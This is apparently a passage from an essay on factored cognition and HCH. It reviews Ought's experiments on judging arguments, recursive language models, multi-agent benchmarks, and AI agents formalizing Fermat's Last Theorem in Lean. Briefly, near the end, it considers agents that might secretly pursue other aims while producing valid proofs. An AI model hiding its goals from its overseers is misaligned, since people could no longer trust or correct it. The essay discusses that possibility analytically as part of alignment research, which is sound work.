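Ought had also hoped that participants would discover good strategies by playing. They came up with some, but many depended on the rules of this game or on features of music reviews. Christiano and William Saunders suggested always asking the experts for a method of choosing between the two answers, and then following it. Christiano hopes H will ask the same kind of question. Ought thought this strategy and three others were promising but that none was enough by itself. It decided that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, needed to work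 on strategies full time.

### Judging one step of an argument

In the next experiment, judges no longer had to think of questions. Ought had experts write out complete arguments in advance and showed judges one step at a time (*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, January 2020).

An expert read a randomly chosen film review by the critic Roger Ebert. The expert then wrote a claim about the review, and had to be at least 90% sure either that it was true or that it was false. In either case, they argued for the claim with subclaims and supported each subclaim with quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

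The judges never saw the review. Some saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Ought called this arrangement a depth-2 tree. At depth 1, judges saw the main claim with quotations but no subclaims, and at depth 0 they saw only the claim.

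Ought analyzed 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. It collected 2,722 judgments across the three depths. A depth-2 tree had about four steps on average, and seven or eight people judged each step.

Ought combined the ratings for each step by taking a chosen percentile and comparing it with a threshold. Suppose four judges rate a step at 10%, 60%, 70% and 90%. The 25th percentile is 47.5%, so the step fails if the threshold is 50%. If the lowest rating were 30% instead, the 25th percentile would be 52.5% and the step would pass. If any step in a tree failed, the tree failed and Ought classified the main claim as false.

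One tree concerned a film that China had banned. According to the main claim, the reviewer was glad that the film's political statement had reached the rest of the world anyway. The expert gave four subclaims:

- The reviewer emphasizes what the film says politically about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasizes its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes how politically charged its reception was.
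- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

In four of this tree's five steps, judges check a subclaim against its quotations. In the fifth, other judges decide whether the subclaims together support the main claim. The main claim is false, because the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political statement. The subclaims seem to support it, but none of them connects the excitement with the politics, and the judges in the fifth step overlooked this gap. The expert who wrote the rebuttals couldn't point it out, because a rebuttal had to be a quotation and no passage in the review described the flaw in the argument.

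### How well the judges did

At depth 0, before participants had seen any evidence, the median rating was 50% for both true and false claims. When they had to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of the 51 claims Ought had collected correctly, which is consistent with guessing.

In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that were accepted, and accuracy is the share of all claims classified correctly. The rows for depths 0 and 1 include all 51 claims.

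| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data. It looked for the highest recall with precision above 80%, so any settings it chose would have high precision. Even at depth 0, where judges were guessing, the search found settings with perfect precision, though they accepted only two claims. The recall at depth 2 is better evidence that the judges could tell some good arguments from bad ones, but Ought didn't test the chosen settings on new trees.

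With other settings, the results at depth 2 were much worse. Using the median rating with a threshold of 75% gave a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.25. Using the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50% gave the same precision and a recall of 0.50. Accepting claims at random would give a precision of about 0.49, since nearly half the claims were true.

Ought used the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold to study individual mistakes. It reports nine false positives, meaning false claims that the method accepted, and lists nine trees, but its table of results for different settings implies eight false positives. Accepting twelve true claims and eight false ones gives the reported precision of 0.60, whereas nine false ones would give 0.57.

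Ought also didn't show that depth 2 worked better than depth 1. The difference in the table is small, and the depth-2 judges who evaluated a main claim from its subclaims could see up to 600 characters, compared with 400 at depth 1. This matters for HCH because its power should come from adding levels.

### Why judges accepted false claims

Ought found two main causes, each of which contributed to eight of the nine false positives. Judges overlooked missing evidence, as with the banned film, and individual steps were still complex. Even with only a few lines to read, a judge might have to weigh a rebuttal against the evidence or notice what a particular phrase in the claim implied.

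Another example shows why short quotations can mislead. A false claim said that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and called the film "a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer was describing immature adults. Various remarks in the review made this clear, including one that an activist was a college graduate, but the expert had trouble fitting them into a short rebuttal.

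Ought expressed the problem in terms of probabilities. If S is the claim, q the supporting quotation and t the full review, then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

A rebuttal could contain only about 200 characters, while the relevant context might be spread through a review of 5,000. To lower the judge's probability for a claim from 60% to 10%, the rest of the review has to divide the odds by 13.5. If ten remarks contributed equally, each would divide the odds by only about 1.3. A rebuttal with room for just one of them would lower the judge's estimate to about 54%, and the claim would still look more likely than not.

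A person who had read the review could say that several remarks imply the activists are adults. Copies in HCH could do this because they answer in their own words, and other copies could then check the remarks. Ought suggested a similar improvement, in which rebuttals could be claims backed by their own evidence, but it hadn't tested this.

The method also rejected 12 true claims. Experts' mistakes in building the arguments contributed substantially to eight of these errors. Indirect evidence was a problem in six. For example, one review had a paragraph that implied the film was good, although no single sentence in it did. The paragraph described at length how a decent woman named Ruth puts up with rude and hostile people until she snaps.

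Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases and hoped eventually to use trees of depth 5. This is difficult because the whole tree fails if one step fails. Suppose every claim has three subclaims. A depth-2 tree then has four steps, and if steps fail independently, a recall of 0.42 means that judges wrongly reject about 20% of valid steps. A depth-5 tree has 121 steps, so to keep the same recall, judges could reject only about 0.7% of valid steps. Smaller steps might be easier to judge, but they would have to be much easier to reduce the error rate that far.

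The results may also not apply to a broader set of claims, as Ought warned. The experts were Ought employees who knew what the experiment was for. They wrote both the claims and the arguments, and their instructions were to pick claims that suited depth-2 trees.

### Practised copies and deeper trees

HCH assumes many copies of one person, who could have practised working together, whereas Ought mostly used different people with little practice. Practice would probably prevent some of the failures. For example, a trained team might write a test for each part of a program, and such tests could have exposed the wrong line in the 41-player chain.

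Copies of one person would also disagree less than Ought's judges, who often gave very different ratings to the same step. But the copies wouldn't necessarily make fewer mistakes. For most steps, the average rating was above 50% even when the claim was false, so people tended to believe what they read. Copies of a typical judge would share this tendency, so voting wouldn't remove it.

It is less clear that practice would help people notice missing evidence. The judges of the banned-film argument had to think of a distinction nobody had pointed out. Byrnes described the same difficulty in engineering projects, but in Ought's experiment it occurred within a single film review.

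The trees were also too small to show what happens at great depth. Ought's unfinished tree had 42 subquestions, whereas Christiano's ten-level tree has over a billion copies. A shallow tree can show that some kind of step is hard to judge, but to learn whether errors level off or grow, researchers would need to measure them at several depths while keeping the amount each judge reads the same. Ought recommended that future experiments control the reading limits and test greater depths.

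These results are therefore only weak evidence against HCH. One commenter thought this was because Ought chose experiments that would support a safety case if they worked, rather than ones that would refute factored cognition if they failed. The partial success with film reviews is also weak evidence for HCH. Anyone could have read the whole review in a few minutes, so the result doesn't show that a group can judge something too large for any member to understand.

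### The move to language models

Evans (2020) announced the film-review results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later commented on the announcement, asking whether this was the final update, since the results didn't seem conclusive and he couldn't find the further experiments Ought had planned. He also asked what this implied about alignment schemes based on factored cognition, but nobody replied there.

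Ought had always intended to replace the participants with AI systems. In 2019 it trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to split up questions such as which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last. The system looked up the parts on Google, combined the results, and answered about 30% of the questions correctly. On estimation problems, such as how many cells are in a tiny frog, the model split the question the way a person did only 15% of the time. Ought called these results weak evidence that the approach was promising.

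After the film-review experiment, Ought turned to forecasting and then to Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds and summarizes academic papers. Ought still divided reasoning into steps, but now people designed the steps and language models carried them out. In the method described in *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), a developer starts with a simple way of dividing a task, runs it on examples with known answers, and finds the step that went wrong. The developer then improves that step, perhaps by splitting it further, and repeats the process.

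They tried this on three tasks and tested the results on held-out examples. The original Elicit method correctly described the placebo used in a medical trial in 25% of 20 cases, and the improved method did so in 65%. Accuracy at reporting how well participants had followed their treatment rose from 53% to 70%, and accuracy on questions about language processing papers rose from 38% to 69%.

Much of the improvement came from finding the right passages in a long paper. The original method often picked a paragraph that didn't contain the answer. For the second and third tasks, the new method gave the model each paragraph and measured how likely the model was to reply that the answer wasn't mentioned there. It treated a paragraph as more relevant when this reply was less likely. Adding worked examples to the prompt, which had little to do with dividing up reasoning, then improved the answers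 further.

The placebo task included a more ambitious decomposition. The model listed the groups in a trial, described what each received, and checked whether any looked like a placebo group. This barely helped to decide whether a trial had used a placebo. Nearly all the improvement, from 71% to 98%, came from asking the question separately for each paragraph and combining the answers. A simple keyword search got 94%, although it was much worse at describing the placebo. Reppert and colleagues acknowledge that most of their decompositions were fairly simple. They also had the correct answers to guide them, which H would not have on a question nobody has solved.

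In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had made Elicit a separate company, sold it Ought's intellectual property and transferred most of its staff to the new company. An independent board of Christiano, Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt made the decision. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years, but said it might resume its activities if Elicit made a profit. Elicit raised $9 million and reported more than 200,000 users a month.

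The new company kept using the idea behind the film-review experiment. In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) had language models split a summary of academic papers into claims and check each claim separately against the papers. They multiplied the probabilities that each claim was correct, so one doubtful claim could give the whole summary a low score, much as one weak step had made a whole tree fail.

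On a test of whether summaries contained invented information, ChatGPT was right 71.2% of the time when it checked each claim in a separate call and 63.3% of the time when it listed and checked all the claims in a single response. GPT-4, a stronger model, gained much less from separate checks, scoring 76.2% compared with 75.5% when it reasoned step by step about the whole summary.

The separate checks were more useful for correcting mistakes. When GPT-4 checked its whole summary at once and then revised it, the number of detected errors rose. When it revised the summary using separate checks of each sentence, the estimated number of errors fell from 0.84 to 0.46 per summary. George and Stuhlmüller inspected about a hundred of GPT-4's judgments themselves. They agreed with all of its judgments that a claim was supported, but with only 66% of its judgments that a claim was unsupported. The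 film-review judges had tended to make the opposite mistake, accepting claims that the evidence didn't support.

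## Experiments with language models that divide their work

Language models can stand in for H's copies more easily than Ought's participants could, because a developer can run many identical copies of a model and control what each one reads. How much we can learn about HCH from such an experiment depends on how little each model copy sees, who decides how to divide the task, and whether anyone can check the answers.

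### Two early tests

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five puzzles, including the shuffling task. In another, the model had to find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links. For comparison, they trained a second model directly on the correct answers.

The amplified model learned without an answer key, using only answers that H put together with its help. It still learned almost as quickly as the comparison model, though it used about twice as much computation per question. The comparison model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only tens of thousands of examples of H splitting up a question.

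So training on a moving target can be stable. But H had a correct rule for splitting every question, which made the training unlikely to settle on false answers. Also, only H worked from small pieces, while the model received the whole network as input each time.

Three years later, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried a messier task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. A fixed program cut each book into passages, and the model summarized each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing the better of two. They only had to read the text the model had received, not the whole book.

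For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15% got a 5, but on average they were much worse than the human summaries.

Summaries of whole books were also rated lower than those from any single step, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating from level to level. Training couldn't easily correct these errors because people compared each new summary only with the text it came from. An accurate summary of a wrong summary could therefore get a good rating.

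Many summaries read like lists of events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir goes from his dislike of politics to a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, and then to American policy in the Middle East. In another mistake, the model wrote that a man in *Pride and Prejudice* was asking to marry the heroine. He asks for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage where he asks.

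Wu and colleagues also worried that chapter summaries would miss themes that build up through many small details, each too minor to include. Ought's film-review judges had the same difficulty with remarks scattered through a review.

### The same problem with less around it

Models can also do better when they see less context. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five models on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The models solved between 73% and 83% of the problems when each prompt contained only one. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when the prompt contained two unrelated problems, and by 2.5 to 10 points when a long extract from Shakespeare came before a single problem.

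The models labeled the Shakespeare as irrelevant and moved on without confusion, but then they reasoned less. In one model examined more closely, the reasoning was 12% shorter than usual before the first candidate answer and 36% shorter after it, and most of the reduction was in checking.

Rodionov and colleagues confirmed this by cutting the last 64 tokens from finished reasoning and letting the model write 64 new ones. The model finished within those 64 tokens 21% of the time when the prompt contained only the problem, and 46% of the time when it also contained 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. With the irrelevant text, the model also used words like "wait" and "alternatively" much less often.

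Workers who each get one small question might therefore check their answers more carefully than a single model doing everything at once. That is an advantage for factored cognition, but the experiment tested only the easy part of it, because the researchers already knew that the two problems were unrelated. Someone dividing up a novel doesn't know in advance which paragraph will explain a request for someone's hand.

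### Models that call themselves

In a recursive language model, the model determines how the work is divided. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) stores a long text as a variable in a programming environment. The top-level model receives only a few facts about the text, such as its length and how it begins. It writes code that searches the text, cuts it up and sends pieces to further model calls, which return their answers to the program. The variable is very close to what Ought called a pointer, since the model can pass on text that was never in its input.

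Zhang and colleagues varied how many levels of calls the model could make. At level 0 it could only run code. At level 1 it could call an ordinary model, and at higher levels those calls could make calls of their own. The table gives scores out of 100 on three tasks. Document search requires answering a question from 1,000 documents, counting requires labelling nearly every line of a long list and adding up the labels, and the pairs task requires finding all pairs of entries that meet some condition.

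| Levels of calls | Document search, GPT-5 | Counting, GPT-5 | Pairs, GPT-5 | Counting, Qwen3-Coder | Pairs, Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 44 | 0.1 | 36 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 88 | 36 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| 1 | 91.3 | 56 | 58 | 48 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 92 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26 | 19 |
| 3 | 92 | 58 | 76 | 32 | 21.1 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on document search because the documents didn't fit in its input. Nearly all of the improvement over that score came from running code, before the model delegated any reasoning to other calls. An ordinary coding agent that read the documents from a file scored slightly higher, at 94%.

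The pairs task is more interesting for HCH because every extra level raised GPT-5's score, and three levels did much better than one. Ought's experiments never showed a clear benefit from adding levels. But the GPT-5 result comes from only one task with 20 questions, and on the other two tasks GPT-5 gained very little after the first level.

For Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model, extra levels hurt performance on average. Its score on document search rose from 45 with one level to 69 with three, but its counting got much worse. It often wrote code with syntax errors, and Zhang and colleagues found that deeper recursion spread these failures to more of the calls. This fits the earlier calculations, in which depth helps only if each worker is reliable enough.

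Another test bears more directly on the dispute over who can find a good decomposition. LongCoT-mini consists of problems whose parts depend on one another. GPT-5.2 solved 39% of them alone, 51% as a recursive model, and 66% when the researchers also gave it hints about how to divide the problems. On mathematics, however, it solved 26% alone, 6% when it chose its own decomposition, and 32% with the hints. The computer science results were similar (40%, 11% and 46%). In both subjects, the model did much worse with its own decomposition than with none, and the researchers' hints raised its score only about six points above what it achieved alone.

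The gains were far larger in chess and logic, where the recursive model with hints solved 99% of the problems. Some of the improvement may have come from programming, because the recursive model could run code, while the model alone answered directly.

Other researchers have since studied the general form of these systems. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), each call works only with the text of its own subproblem and returns only an answer, much like a copy in weak HCH. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) leaves the output undefined if the calls never return to the top. The least solution of the HCH equation does the same, keeping only the answers from trees that finish. In the experiments, a step limit ensures that every run ends.

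Zhang and colleagues scored the models' answers against a key that the models didn't have. The results are good evidence that dividing the work can make a model more capable. They provide much less evidence about whether such a system could recognize a wrong answer to a question that has no key.

### Which tasks gain from division

A model can also divide a problem inside a single response by reasoning step by step, so this is a better baseline than answering at once. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of splitting a task with this baseline, all using the small model GPT-4o-mini. In the best of these, a planner listed the subtasks and the dependencies among them, and separate calls carried them out. This method averaged 69.4 points across the benchmarks, compared with 65.7 for step-by-step reasoning, and used about four times as many tokens.

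The whole gain from dividing the work came from one task, which asks for a story that includes the answers to five or ten trivia questions. Division raised the score on that task by 12 to 15 points. Trivia questions are easy to separate because no answer depends on another. On the other four benchmarks, which covered mathematics, programming and questions about texts, step-by-step reasoning averaged 73.2 and the planner averaged 72.1.

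Liu and colleagues then varied the sizes of the planner and the workers on mathematics problems. Larger workers improved the results more than a larger planner did. HCH relies on the opposite hope, that dividing a problem well enough can make up for workers with modest abilities. But these were exam problems, which don't need very inventive plans.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents and teams more broadly. They tested 260 combinations of nine models, five arrangements and six benchmarks. In one arrangement, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In others, a coordinator assigned and reviewed the work, or the agents discussed the task with one another.

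Teams did best on financial analysis, where a single agent succeeded 35% of the time and a team with a coordinator succeeded 63% of the time, because the members could look into different sources at once. Teams did worst on planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where a single agent succeeded 57% of the time and teams succeeded only 17% to 35% of the time, depending on the type of team. For example, to build a type of wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted it. A team assigned the recipe to one member, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, and only the third did anything useful.

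All the team arrangements did slightly worse than one agent on software engineering, although Kim and colleagues tested each combination on only 20 problems. Across the benchmarks, they found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total number of steps as a single agent. This comparison is fair for a developer who pays for every step, but it is stricter than the factored cognition hypothesis requires, since the hypothesis allows enormous waste. In HCH, each copy gets as much time as a person working alone. The teams' losses in Minecraft therefore don't show that dividing work fails when computation is plentiful. The gain in finance is more impressive because the team had no extra steps.

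Kim and colleagues report that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times and teams with a coordinator 4.4 times. These are estimates from the agents' logs of how much extra work coordination failures caused, and they are easy to misread as failure rates. When they counted failed tasks, teams failed on average only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. But the team with a coordinator failed 43% less often than a single agent in finance, while the separate agents failed nearly twice as often in Minecraft.

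Coordination overhead also depends on the size of the team. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), groups of agents built web applications, and the number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose again in larger groups. This result concerns token use, not the quality of the applications.

### Proofs with a checker at every step

Mathematics allows far larger teams, because a computer can check each piece of work. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They wrote about 13 million lines in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. If each of the proof's 29,511 theorems had a 1% chance of containing an unnoticed mistake, the chance that all were right would be about 1 in 10¹²⁹.

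The agents worked on a platform called Prove2Me, which kept a shared graph of statements. To prove one statement, an agent could assume others, which became that statement's children in the graph. Lean checked that the statement followed from its children, but the platform marked it as proved only once the children had proofs too.

Suppose an agent adds a false lemma. Another agent may write a valid proof that relies on it, and Lean will accept that step. But nobody can prove the lemma itself, so every proof that relies on it stays incomplete, including any proof of the main theorem. The lemma can waste days of work, but a convincing argument won't get Lean to accept it, which removes the selection for persuasive messages that Wentworth feared.

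Checking lemmas one at a time can miss circular reasoning, because two lemmas could each assume the other, just as copies in HCH can support each other's false answer about a repeating chess position. To rule this out, the plan for the final recheck, quoted in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, included a test that no chain of assumptions leads back to its start. In HCH terms, the absence of such loops makes the proof well-founded. The team then recompiled all the theorems and built the whole tree as a single project.

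People also had to check that the agents had proved the right theorem. A separate program confirmed that the final statement matched a reference version. The agents' own intermediate definitions needed less scrutiny, because a strange definition does no harm if Lean can still derive the correct final statement from it.

The checker can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean show a bogus short proof of the theorem as correct. Anthropic also ran its proof through a second checker, which other programmers had written independently in a different language. The second checker accepted every step. An independently written checker is a better second check than another copy of the same model.

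Other projects have reached a similar scale. The company Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of every finite group. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the formalization has about 43 million lines.

A team at Tsinghua University had already formalized four theorems from the same area. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that the network of results contains 30,298 statements and that its longest chain of dependencies has 458 levels. Christiano's example of a tree that might discover general relativity has ten. Because Lean checks each link, the extra levels don't make the chain less reliable.

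### Who divided the proofs

Mathematicians had already done much of the hardest work of dividing the proof into parts. Claude's proof follows other mathematicians' simplified version of the argument Andrew Wiles published in 1995. Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalize the theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's proof but a great deal about formalization, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Anthropic likewise distinguishes the proof from AI work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics.

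The agents still had to divide much of the work themselves. Wiles's paper is 129 pages long and leaves out many steps that specialists take for granted. People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally told the agents which part to do first. The agents wrote the rest of the statements and sometimes found an easier route than the one they had planned. On the fourth day, one agent was checking a lemma that another expected to take a few days, and noticed that the proof idea depended on a much deeper theorem, which the project had rated at months of work.

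Axiom gave its agents a more detailed plan, an initial blueprint that drew on 139 papers and books and set out 108 milestones. The blueprint appears on the project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

One argument from the literature was flawed, and the final proof takes another route. According to a report on the Chinese site 虎嗅网, *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the argument dated from 1986 and relied on a claim that is false for a known type of group. The AI system worked with two mathematicians who had spent years on the classification, and proved a new theorem to fill the gap. Lean can therefore expose a bad decomposition as well as a bad answer, but someone still has to find a better decomposition.

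These projects don't show how workers who lack a concept could invent it, which was Yudkowsky's question. If the copies in a tree had never heard of modular forms, one of the main ideas in Wiles's proof, they would have no reason to ask the questions the agents asked.

### How much each agent saw

Lean needed very little context to check a proof, but the agents that wrote the proofs had much more. They could search the shared graph, read one another's messages and remember earlier work. Anthropic's first attempts, made without Prove2Me, failed. DAPLab, which built the platform, reports in *Prove2Me* (2026) that the agents lost track of dependencies and repeated each other's work. The proof depended on every agent being able to see at least an outline of the whole project.

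One case resembles Steven Byrnes's stories about engineering. The agents expected a step in the proof to take weeks, but one of them finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes. It explained that a proof it had written a few days earlier already contained the difficult part "in disguise". A worker who had seen only the new question wouldn't have known this.

Where the agents did work in isolation, they wasted a lot of effort. Each theorem had its own file, and about two in five of the theorem statements in those files repeat one from another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Christiano had accepted this kind of inefficiency. The repetition made the proof long and hard to maintain, but didn't make any of the proof false.

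So the proofs are very strong evidence that people can trust an enormous piece of reasoning nobody has read, if each step has an exact test. They are weaker evidence that workers with little context can produce such reasoning.

### Correct proofs and trustworthy agents

A correct proof is also weak evidence about the aims of the agents that wrote it, because Lean would accept valid proofs even from an agent that secretly wanted something else. The method is attractive for safety because people can use the result without first settling whether the agents are trustworthy.

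The published excerpts from the run include some encouraging behavior. When a colleague excitedly asked whether the agents had formalized the whole theorem, one agent replied that they had proved it on the platform but the independent recheck was still to come. However, Claude chose most of the excerpts, so we can't infer from them how often the agents were this careful.

The project most resembled HCH when agents reviewed each other's statements before anyone tried to prove them. They judged whether the statements were true without a proof for Lean to check. The reviewers caught several false statements early, but they also made mistakes. On the last day, one admitted that it had approved a false lemma, after another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about.

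That evening the same thing nearly happened again. An agent had approved a lemma by using a rule for cancelling a term on one side of an equation when the term was on the other side. It found the mistake only after another agent objected. If both had missed it, the lemma would have stayed unproved, and someone would eventually have asked why. If the agents had been choosing a transit system, their reviews would have been the only check.
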